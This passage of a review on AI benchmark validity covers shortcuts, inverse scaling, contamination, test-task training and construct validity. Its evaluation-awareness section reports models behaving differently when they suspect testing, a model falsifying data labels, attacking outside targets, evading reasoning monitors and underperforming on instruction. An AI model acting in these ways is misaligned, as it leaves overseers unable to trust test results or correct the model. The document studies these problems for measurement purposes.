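The result still holds for BERT. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that ordinary fine-tuning gave 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the overlap items where the shortcut fails. A training method that counteracts discovered shortcuts raised the score on those items to 54.3% and lowered the MNLI score by 0.9 points. Results with the new method varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 points over three seeds.

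These experiments show that models with the same good benchmark score can differ in important behaviour. They reveal little about the effect of size, because all of McCoy and colleagues' copies had the same hypothesis space. Researchers have to compare models of different sizes to measure that effect.

### Whether larger models do better on every question

*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) compares small and large models question by question. Two BERT models of the same size, fine-tuned with different random seeds, disagree on about 8% of MNLI questions even when their overall accuracy differs by only 0.1 points. If we took one small and one large model and listed the questions that only the small one gets right, most of those questions would therefore be there by chance.

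Zhong and colleagues pretrained each of five sizes of BERT ten times and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each task. This gave them 50 models per size for each task, and they counted how many of the 50 answered each question correctly. They also made two mixed groups, each with half of the small models and half of the large ones. Any difference between these groups had to be random, so they used it to estimate how large a gap chance alone could create.

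"Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?" compared BERT-mini, which has four layers, with BERT-large, which has 24. On 4.2% of MNLI questions, the large models' success rate was at least 40 percentage points lower than the small models'. When models of both sizes were mixed into groups to measure differences due to chance, a gap of that size appeared on 0.35% of questions. Subtracting this gives a lower bound of just under 4% for the share of questions on which the larger model really is worse. Across MNLI and two other tasks, the bound was between 1% and 4%, while the larger model's overall accuracy was 2 to 10 points higher.

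Some of these questions had incorrect labels. One of the researchers checked a sample without knowing which questions came from the group where large models did worse. On MNLI, 66% of the labels in that group were correct, compared with 86% elsewhere. Wrong labels therefore explain only part of the effect. The researchers found no pattern in the correctly labelled questions, so there is no evidence that a particular shortcut was responsible.

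The same study measured how much a model's answers depend on chance. Variance from fine-tuning rose from 0.036 in the smallest model to 0.043 in the largest, but variance from pretraining fell from 0.017 to 0.007, so the total barely changed, from 0.053 to 0.050. Size had a clearer effect on another GLUE task, judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that, across 1,000 fine-tuning runs per model, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 points for BERT-large. That is a reason to distrust a single run of a large model, though unstable training is not the same as reliance on a shortcut.

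### Tasks on which scores fall with size

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which models do worse as they grow, seemed to provide stronger evidence against large models. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners out of 99 submissions. It compares models mainly by the computation used in training, which usually rises with the number of parameters.

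One winning task, NeQA, inserts "not" into multiple-choice questions, such as "A beagle is not a type of _____?", with the options "dog" and "pigeon". Small models guess and get about half right. Larger ones have learned that a beagle is a dog but overlook the "not", so they choose "dog" and score below chance. McKenzie and colleagues call the question without the "not" a distractor task. They also found cases where models repeated memorised phrases instead of following instructions, copied human errors, or relied on accidental patterns in a prompt's worked examples.

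A smaller model can outscore a larger one without being better at the task. In the Modus Tollens task, models had to judge an argument of the form "if John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; therefore he has no pet". Small models scored close to 100% and large ones close to zero. McKenzie and colleagues think this is probably because the right answer was always "Yes". A small model that always answered "Yes" would get full marks without following the argument. In that case, the scores would misrepresent the small models' ability at least as badly as the large models'.

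Several of the trends later reversed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. As the models got larger, scores kept falling on four tasks, rose throughout on one, and fell and then rose again on the other six. Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor, medium-sized ones can do only the distractor, and large ones can ignore it. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it directly. Adding one solved example to the prompt ended the steady decline on the four tasks where scores had kept falling.

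Scores can rise again among the largest models and still be poor. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the largest PaLM model scored below the smallest on three of the tasks that Wei and colleagues count as U-shaped, including NeQA. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens but worse than chance on Memo Trap, where the model has to end a familiar saying with an unfamiliar word. On a task about ignoring instructions hidden in a text, performance improved with model size at first and then got worse. The trend among smaller models was therefore a poor guide to how larger ones would perform.

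### Shortcuts in prompts

A prompt can itself give a model a shortcut. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted cues in a prompt's worked examples. For instance, they might add the sentence "This is a shortcut." to every example with one label, then to test items whose correct label was the other one. A model that had learned to rely on the sentence would get those items wrong. The researchers concluded that larger models are more likely to take such shortcuts.

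Their figures only partly support this. A planted word lowered accuracy on three sets of reviews by an average of 34 points for GPT-2 large and one point for the smallest GPT-2. But the smallest GPT-2 scored only 50% to 52% on the unaltered reviews, so it had learned neither the task nor the word. The OPT models could do the task, so comparing them is fairer. With a planted sentence, the models with 1.3, 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters lost an average of 30, 34, 31 and 33 points, with no clear trend. With a planted word, they lost 10, 6, 9 and 20 points, so the evidence comes largely from the biggest model.

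Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested prompted models on HANS items. They too concluded that larger models use shortcuts more. When the prompt included three solved MNLI examples, Meta's Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 75%, 49% and 4% on the overlap items where the shortcut fails, which means the largest model answered "follows" to almost all of them.

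However, the pattern disappeared when the prompt changed. With no solved examples, the three models scored 40%, 42% and 41%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning instead, they scored 46%, 75% and 70%. The failure was not limited to large models, since ChatGLM3, with only 6 billion parameters, scored zero with the solved examples.

Without being given any examples, GPT-4 got all of the HANS overlap items right where the shortcut fails and 97% where it works, so it was not simply preferring one answer. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions was 86%, but this fell to 54% when Yuan and colleagues added an irrelevant true statement, such as "and green is not red", to the second sentence. This drop would have been hard to predict from the HANS results, which showed only that GPT-4 could avoid one known shortcut.

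### Evidence that stronger models are more robust

Other work finds that robustness improves along with accuracy. On Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test, for example, the better models tended to lose the least accuracy. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that the pattern holds generally for language models. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science. Each question appeared under 24 conditions that should not affect the answer, such as a paraphrase, different worked examples or stray characters in the prompt. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

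Accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in consistency. Some of this is arithmetic, because a model that is always right is always consistent. But a model that is right 96% of the time, with its errors scattered independently, would be right under all 24 conditions on only 38% of questions (0.96^24). On the film reviews, where accuracy was between 95% and 97%, the models were consistent on 81% to 94%. They made most of their errors on a few hard questions and kept getting the easy ones right however the researchers presented them.

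Larger size may also have improved consistency. OpenAI's two openly released gpt-oss models, with roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters, scored within a point of each other on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues infer that researchers can spend less effort measuring robustness separately, and that models are ready for use on older tasks they have mastered. The first conclusion goes too far if robustness includes resistance to shortcuts. All their changes preserve the meaning of the question, whereas HANS changes the meaning and keeps the words. A model that relies on word overlap can therefore give the same wrong answer under all 24 conditions and count as perfectly consistent. They acknowledge that their results may not extend to changes in meaning or deliberate attacks, and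 they tested no closed models.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) includes closed models in its study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Longer reasoning did little harm to accuracy on the old Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, so the researchers built new ones. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematical statements and asks how many fruits there are. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the researchers made it reason for longer, while the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less.

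The largest drop was DeepSeek R1's, from 70% to 30%, when Gema and colleagues took five answers to each question and sorted them by length. They did not find this drop when they set the amount of reasoning themselves. Longer reasoning may not have caused the errors, since a model may write more because it is already confused. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) uses the same sorting method and finds that when the prompt contains distractors, longer answers are less accurate on every benchmark and model it covers. Without distractors, the results are mixed. Both studies show that capable recent models can still follow irrelevant cues, but they provide little evidence about the hypothesis space, which stays the same however long a trained model reasons.

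### Whether a larger hypothesis space produces more shortcuts

An experiment could show that a larger hypothesis space produces more shortcuts only if it varied the model's capacity, kept the data and training the same, and measured reliance on a known shortcut. Some results of this kind are unfavourable to larger models. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Sagawa and others in which larger models without pretraining did worse on rare subgroups, where a cue that usually works tends to fail. But they also cite two studies in which larger pretrained models coped better with unfamiliar data.

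*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) comes close to the ideal experiment, but its transformers have only one or two layers. It planted a shortcut in their training data, and the two-layer models avoided it more often. The mix of training examples mattered even more. One two-layer design generalised correctly in 93% of cases with one mix and 0% with another. In this experiment, extra capacity made it possible to learn the intended rule, but whether a model learned it depended on the data.

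A small hypothesis space can encourage shortcuts because it may not contain the intended function. No amount of training can make the single artificial neuron described earlier compute "exactly one bit is 1". At best, it can compute a function such as "at least one bit is 1", which is right on three of the four inputs. If a test leaves out the fourth input, where both bits are 1, the neuron can get a perfect score with this shortcut. A larger network with the same score could have learned either function. Its score is therefore more ambiguous than the neuron's, but it may get the missing input right, while the neuron will get it wrong.

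The evidence therefore supports only the weaker claim that a larger hypothesis space allows more functions that pass a test and fail elsewhere. Underspecification is common in practice, but researchers have not shown that enlarging the space generally makes trained models rely more on shortcuts. In the studies above, the effect of size changed direction depending on the prompt, the training data and the range of sizes compared.

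D'Amour and colleagues advise treating a result on a diagnostic test as a fact about one trained model, and repeating the training before drawing conclusions about the training method. McCoy and colleagues were able to fine-tune BERT 100 times, but pretraining a leading model even a few times for this purpose would be very expensive. Testers of large models therefore usually have to look for shortcuts in the one version they have, and look again when the developer releases the next.

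## Memorised questions, training for the test and models that recognise tests

A benchmark's items stay the same for years, while the text that models learn from contains more copies of well-known tests and more practice material in the same style each year. A question that measured arithmetic in 2021 may measure a later model's memory of the answer or familiarity with the format. Tests of how a model behaves have a further weakness, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently.

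### How test items reach the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data contains benchmark items or close copies of them. Much of it is probably accidental, because researchers publish benchmarks on the web, often with the answers, and developers later collect web text in bulk to train models. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that take improper shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, also lists two less obvious sources, paraphrased items and datasets derived from the benchmark. A developer who searches only for exact matches can miss both.

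For *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on paraphrased test questions. It then scored about as well as GPT-4 on the originals, and the usual search for matching strings did not catch the paraphrases. The model was far weaker than GPT-4 in general, so its score came from the training data, not its size.

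Some developers now check more thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including several in mathematics, looking for shared strings, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This kind of check covers only the tasks that developers add themselves. If they start from a model that someone else pretrained, its pretraining data may already include the test.

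### Why larger models remember more

A test question in the training data affects the score only if the model retains something from it. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues measured retention in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), using the GPT-Neo models, which range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text. They gave a model the opening of a passage from that text and had it repeatedly add the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). They counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

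Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the memorised share of passages by about 19 percentage points. To check how much of this was guessing, the researchers also tested a version of GPT-2 trained on different text. It completed about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so guessing explains only a small part of the result.

The models were also much more likely to reproduce a passage that appeared many times in the collection than one that appeared once or twice. Longer openings increased the rate too, with the 6-billion-parameter model completing 33% of passages after a 50-token opening and 65% after a 450-token one. These figures come from a sample with unusually many repeated passages. For the whole collection, Carlini and colleagues put the memorised share at 1% or more.

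This is good evidence for one part of the case against old benchmarks, because the models were trained on the same text and differed only in size. But a model of any size cannot memorise a test item that was not in its training data, and it is much less likely to memorise an item from one obscure page than one that hundreds of websites have copied. A test's age matters mainly because copies accumulate. A model that can recite a question also may not know its answer, so these percentages don't show how many points memorisation has added to a benchmark score.

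### What new questions reveal

To measure how much memorisation raises a model's score, researchers compare its score on the old items with its score on new ones of the same kind. Suppose the model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the old items and has a true accuracy of *a*, which is what it would score on new ones. If the memorised items are of average difficulty, it scores *c* + (1 − *c*)*a* on the old test, which is *c*(1 − *a*) above its true accuracy. Memorising 20% of the answers therefore adds 8 points if the model's true accuracy is 60%, but only 1 point if it is 95%. When a model has almost mastered the task, memorisation changes its score very little and is hard to detect.

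These comparisons have mainly used GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems from 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), by Zhang, Da and colleagues, introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from language models. GSM1k matches GSM8K in features such as the number of steps and how often people solve the problems. If a model is right 80% of the time, chance alone could produce a difference of about 3 points between its scores on two sets of this size.

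The largest drop on the new problems was 8 points. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. This suggests that the developers' choice of training data mattered more than model size, although the strongest models were also too close to full marks to lose much. The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K items. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but this accounted for only about a third of the variation, so memorised wording was probably not the only cause.

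*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) produced new problems with less work, by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filling each one with 50 different combinations of names and numbers. Most of the models scored somewhat higher on the original problems than they averaged on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. GPT-4o, however, scored about 95% on both the originals and the new versions. Its accuracy fell to about 63% only when the researchers added an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average. A model with no memory of GSM8K could also fail to ignore such a remark.

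Harder tests leave more room for inflated scores, and even leading models of the time did much worse when problems on such tests were altered. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) collected 522 problems from the Putnam competition, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, solved 41.9% of them. The researchers rewrote 100 of the problems with different variables and constants, and the model's accuracy on these was 19.6 percentage points lower than on the matching originals. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) altered 279 difficult problems so that the original method of solution no longer worked, and the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by about 16 points. Some of that loss may be because the altered problems were harder. But the researchers also found models using the old method where it no longer applied, which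 suggests that a model can memorise a procedure as well as an answer.

Size, training data and the age of the test usually change together. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating their effects. The researchers gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely copied set of competition problems, and asked them to complete the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so for only 3.8%, and it is about the same size, so the difference must come from training. The test's date mattered as well, because the Qwen model completed none of the problems exactly in a set published after its release.

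The study also shows how contamination can mislead researchers. Other groups had reported that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when a training procedure rewarded them at random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the procedure on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. The gains from random rewards had apparently depended on problems the models had already memorised.

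Old tests are not always contaminated, and researchers who looked for effects of contamination in old inference tests found none. Developers can keep a test's questions private to prevent direct copying, but private tests have saturated too.

### Practising the task without seeing the items

A developer can remove every test question from the training data and still prepare a model for the test, for example by including thousands of other multiple-choice questions or worked arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They are concerned that models receive very different amounts of it, so a higher score may mean only that a model had more practice, though they do not regard such training as cheating.

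They compared more than 50 openly available base models, which have finished their general training on text but not the later training that turns them into assistants. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and developers had trained some before November 2023 and some after. At equal training computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, and their lead on GSM8K was more than twice as large. Developers seemed to have learned to use computation more efficiently.

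The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other sources for MMLU and several hundred thousand worked maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and afterwards the newer models had no significant advantage over older models trained with the same amount of computation.

The effect of changing the question format supports this explanation. Testers can compare the probabilities a model assigns to the full text of each answer, or they can list the answers as A to D and ask for a letter. Newer models had no clear advantage on two older tests, ARC and HellaSwag, with full-text scoring. They gained one when the researchers put the same questions into the lettered format of MMLU, but it disappeared once older and newer models had equal practice. The advantage therefore probably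 came from experience with the format.

The results also bear on emergence, in which an ability seems to be missing in smaller models and then appears in larger ones. GPT-3's jump on MMLU at its largest size is an example. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, after equal practice, much smaller models scored above chance and accuracy rose more smoothly with computation. Part of the earlier jump had come from learning how to answer this type of question. Before practice, the test underestimated the small models' knowledge, whereas the usual complaint is that old tests overestimate large models.

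For MMLU, the practice questions covered other material, so they probably taught the format more than the 57 subjects. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because several hundred thousand mathematics problems could teach a model a good deal of arithmetic. Training all the models on them may therefore have given the older models a real skill that the newer ones already had. The experiment shows that older models could match the newer ones on GSM8K with little extra training, but that might be possible even if the newer models' lead reflected real skill.

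*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) extends the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Without fine-tuning, different benchmarks often ranked the models differently, even when they were meant to measure similar skills. Fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's own training questions before the test made the rankings agree much more closely. How well a model handled unfamiliar text also became a better predictor of its scores.

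Fine-tuning a model before the test measures how well it could do after standard preparation. This is useful to someone choosing a model to adapt, but someone who plans to use the model as it comes needs to know how it performs without that preparation. Fine-tuning is also expensive, and outsiders cannot do it in the same way when the developer keeps the model's parameters private.

### Gains that match a benchmark without wider learning

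Practice for a test can inflate a model's score, and the model may also learn less overall if that practice replaces more varied training. *Benchmark Shadows* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for gains on targeted tests that come without a proportional gain in wider ability. A model can make such gains without having seen any test items if its training data leans towards the patterns that raise scores on a particular test.

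They trained a model with about 0.6 billion parameters from scratch under four conditions. The baseline run used varied text throughout. The second run used the same text but spent longer at a high learning rate, which makes each training step move the parameters further. The third used only a tenth of the examples in the first half of training and repeated each ten times. For the fourth, another language model rewrote the first half into plainer, more common forms, for example by translating computer programs into a single programming language and replacing rare words with frequent ones. The third and fourth runs returned to the baseline text for the second half.

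Zou and colleagues measured these models' weights rather than their test scores. One measurement is the share of weight matrices (the tables of numbers that make up most of the model) whose statistics fall in a range that earlier work associates with healthy training.

| Training condition | Share in the healthy range at the end |
|---|---|
| Varied text (baseline) | 78.6% |
| Same text, learning rate kept high | 61.2% |
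| Tenfold repetition in the first half | 81.3% |
| Simplified text in the first half | 77.2% |

The paper concludes that a model recovers well from repetition but that simplified text has a lasting effect. By this measure, the lasting effect is 1.4 points, less than a tenth of the effect of the change in learning rate. Layer-by-layer measurements show clearer differences in the run with simplified text. But another experiment in the paper gives a reason to doubt the overall measure. Removing repeated prompts from a training set lowered the healthy share from 61.6% to 58.9%, yet scores improved in four of five groups of benchmarks.

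The evidence about test scores comes from three existing models that handle both images and text, all with about 4 billion parameters and derived from the same base model. AndesVL scored highest on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, with 96.0. But on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, it scored 27.1, while Qwen3-VL scored 51.6 and InternVL3.5 scored 54.4. A buyer who looked only at the document test would get a very misleading impression of AndesVL's mathematical ability.

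The three models are the same size, so parameter count cannot explain this. Their training data might, but Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differ in design and training method, and that the comparison shows only a correlation. A developer may also have chosen to specialise in documents, in which case the high score accurately measures a narrow ability. *Benchmark Shadows* makes it plausible that training for a benchmark narrows what a model learns. Establishing this would require training otherwise identical models with and without the benchmark-like data and comparing their scores on unrelated tests.

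### Models that recognise a test

BERT could not act on the fact that a GLUE item was a test, but the output of recent models sometimes mentions that they are being tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it, according to the model's system card, a technical report that a developer publishes with a release. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

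One way to measure whether models recognise tests is to ask them. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each one was to be a test. Given a random transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would assign the higher probability to the one from a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the people in the study and 50% for guessing.

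In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues studied 15 models from four families, with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell test prompts from ordinary ones by a model's internal activity, rather than by asking the model. The probes worked better on larger models, and the improvement followed a regular curve. This is direct evidence of an effect of size, but a successful probe shows only that the information is present inside the model. The model may not use it, and larger models probably represent many other features of a prompt more clearly too.

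To judge whether the newest models recognise a test, testers mostly rely on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception and sabotage. In 41.1% of samples, Astra wrote that it might be under evaluation, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning-effort setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%.

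OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed commentary on the card, includes among the card's main findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Together these findings make measurements of evaluation awareness less certain, because a count of written remarks misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. Mowshowitz expects future versions to recognise every test unless OpenAI changes course. This forecast is based on a trend over only a few models, but it is reasonable for testers to plan for it.

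### Why recognition matters more for conduct than for skill

Knowing that a mathematics problem comes from a test does not help a model solve it, so a correct proof shows that the model could produce it, whatever it believed about the situation. A test of conduct measures what a model will do when it has a choice, such as whether it will use a password without permission. In such a test, the model's belief that someone is watching can change the result without changing how it would act elsewhere.

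There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues raised and lowered models' awareness that they were being tested. The models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from a user, when their awareness was raised, and more when it was lowered.

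The error grows with the share of tests that a model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *h* when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests and never mistakes real use for a test, testers will measure a rate of (1 − *r*)*h*. If *r* is 41%, the measured rate is 59% of the true one, and testers could correct for the error. If *r* is 99%, the measured rate is only 1% of the true one, and a test could easily find no misbehaviour.

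Apollo's results show why unwritten recognition is the greater worry. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. If Astra's written remarks captured all of its awareness, and the overall rate of 41% applied to this task, correcting for awareness would raise its falsification rate to only about 0.3%. Awareness of that extent cannot explain the improvement over Sol, but silent recognition of nearly every run as a test could. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's good conduct.

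Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it mistakes its environment for a toy one. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which it could attack outside targets. Astra did so in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute could not tell whether this influenced its actions. If Astra attacked only targets it recognised as fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones.

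Tests of skill are not completely safe either, because a model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately do badly. Astra could underperform without detection when OpenAI instructed it to, though this does not show that it would do so without the instruction. A low score on such a test is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

OpenAI suggests that tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded can be treated like contaminated ones. The comparison is useful for interpreting scores, but the two problems have different causes. A new test removes memorised answers but does not always stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. Astra often suspected a simulation in the Security Institute's cybersecurity challenges, even though the institute had built them for this evaluation. Model size is also not the only influence on recognition. OpenAI found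 that Astra's reasoning about grading and monitoring increased slightly during training, by an amount that depended on the dataset, although training does not add parameters to a model.

Realism also matters, and testers can check it by comparing the test with real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial environment. A model may find a high-stakes request suspicious in any setting. If it would react the same way in real use, the test still represents real use fairly well. If only the artificial environment makes the model suspicious, the result may not apply to real use.

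OpenAI tried a version of this comparison with 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models. It replayed each task up to the last step and let Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol finish it in a simulated workspace. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mixture of models. Another model, given pairs of real and simulated records, wrongly picked Astra's simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from guessing.

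Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct in these tasks, 53% fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had written about a possible test, the reduction was about 57%. The improvement therefore did not depend on the tasks in which Astra wrote that it might be in a test. A realistic replay of ordinary work gives better evidence here than an artificial trap, although it can only include situations that have already come up.

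## Whether the same test measures the same ability in small and large models

Suppose a current model scores 20 points higher than BERT on RTE. If RTE scores depend on the ability to draw inferences in the same way in both models, the gap shows how much better the newer model is at drawing them. But BERT may have relied on overlapping words, and the newer model may have memorized some of the test pairs. The gap would then have no clear meaning. Psychologists face this problem when they give one test to children and adults, or to speakers of different languages. They have developed theories of what makes a test valid and statistical checks for whether a test works the same way in different groups.

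### Three accounts of validity

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a network of relations to other constructs and to observable behaviour. Part of what "reasoning" means, for example, is that people who are good at it tend to do well on syllogisms and number sequences and to have good working memories. A reasoning test is valid if its scores show the relations the theory predicts. Before using RTE on large models, a researcher who accepted this account would give many of them RTE and other tests. RTE scores should correlate strongly with scores on other inference tests and less strongly with scores on tests of other abilities, such as factual recall. The researcher would need to measure these correlations among large models because they might differ from those among models of BERT's size.

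Samuel Messick (1989) and later Michael Kane treated validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) applies this account to benchmarks. The score and a set of assumptions must together imply the conclusion. A researcher therefore states the conclusion, lists the conditions it depends on, collects evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Researchers often conclude that a model will do about as well on further questions of the same kind, which partly depends on the test questions being independent of the model. Someone who fine-tuned BERT on RTE's training split had fairly good reason to assume this independence. The assumption needs new evidence for a model trained on a huge amount of web text, because the RTE pairs come from competitions held years earlier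 and may appear in that text.

Denny Borsboom's 2004 causal account of validity is the most demanding. The attribute being tested must exist in whatever takes the test, and differences in the attribute must cause the differences in scores. A researcher would have to show that large models have an ability to draw inferences and that changing this ability changes their RTE scores. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt Borsboom's definition and point out that machine-learning researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can alter a model's parameters, training data or prompt and see how its scores change.

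Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for Cronbach and Meehl's account of construct validity. He objects to Borsboom's account because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Research on the inner mechanisms of models might one day provide an answer, but so far it has mostly found mechanisms for narrow concepts and tasks, such as the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. He thinks it would be too strict to avoid speaking of a model's capabilities until then, because the word helps people predict what models will do. He also objects that Messick and Kane explain how to justify a conclusion but offer little help in working out what the construct is. Kane himself accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network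 to support them.

Networks are also practical for language models because running another task on the same model is easy, whereas psychologists can rarely test the same people on dozens of constructs. Freiesleben recommends drawing up the network before writing any test items. He would start from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely supported theory of human cognitive abilities, in which reasoning is one of several broad abilities that each cover many narrow tasks. He grants that reasoning may have a different place among a language model's abilities.

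This is a sensible way to decide what a test ought to correlate with, but almost all benchmarks correlate with one another, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence about what either measures. Sühr and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem. If existing benchmarks fail to measure intelligence, a new benchmark that agrees with them probably fails too, and they may agree only because they all reflect model size and the amount of training data. A network's predictions of low correlation are therefore more informative than its predictions of high correlation.

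### How often benchmark makers check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. A team of 29 experts recorded how each paper defined what it was measuring, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others meant to measure something similar, which is about the least that Cronbach and Meehl would ask for. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate, because two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately well.

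The review also describes ways a test can measure something besides the intended ability. Questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so success on them does not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which some models have difficulty producing. Complicated instructions can also lower weaker models' scores disproportionately. The test then partly measures instruction-following in weak models, but mainly the intended ability in strong ones.

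Bean and colleagues' figures are little help in judging whether tests for small models were better or worse, because only 14 of the 2,189 papers they initially considered date from 2018 or 2019, and most of the benchmarks they reviewed appeared when large models were already common. Their results suggest that replacing an old test with a recent one doesn't guarantee validity.

### When scores from two groups are comparable

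Psychologists use a simple equation to check whether a test works the same way in two groups:

*x* = τ + λη + ε

Here *x* is the score on a test or a single item, and η is the ability the test is meant to measure. The intercept τ is the expected score when η is zero on the chosen scale. The loading λ is the number of points by which the score rises for each extra unit of ability, and ε stands for everything else that affects the score. Measurement invariance requires τ and λ to be the same in every group. (Sühr and colleagues quote a stricter definition, in which test-takers of equal ability must have the same whole distribution of scores whatever their group.)

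If the loadings match but the intercepts differ, researchers can compare improvements in one group with improvements in the other, but not the groups' levels of ability. If the loadings also differ, a five-point improvement reflects a different gain in ability in each group.
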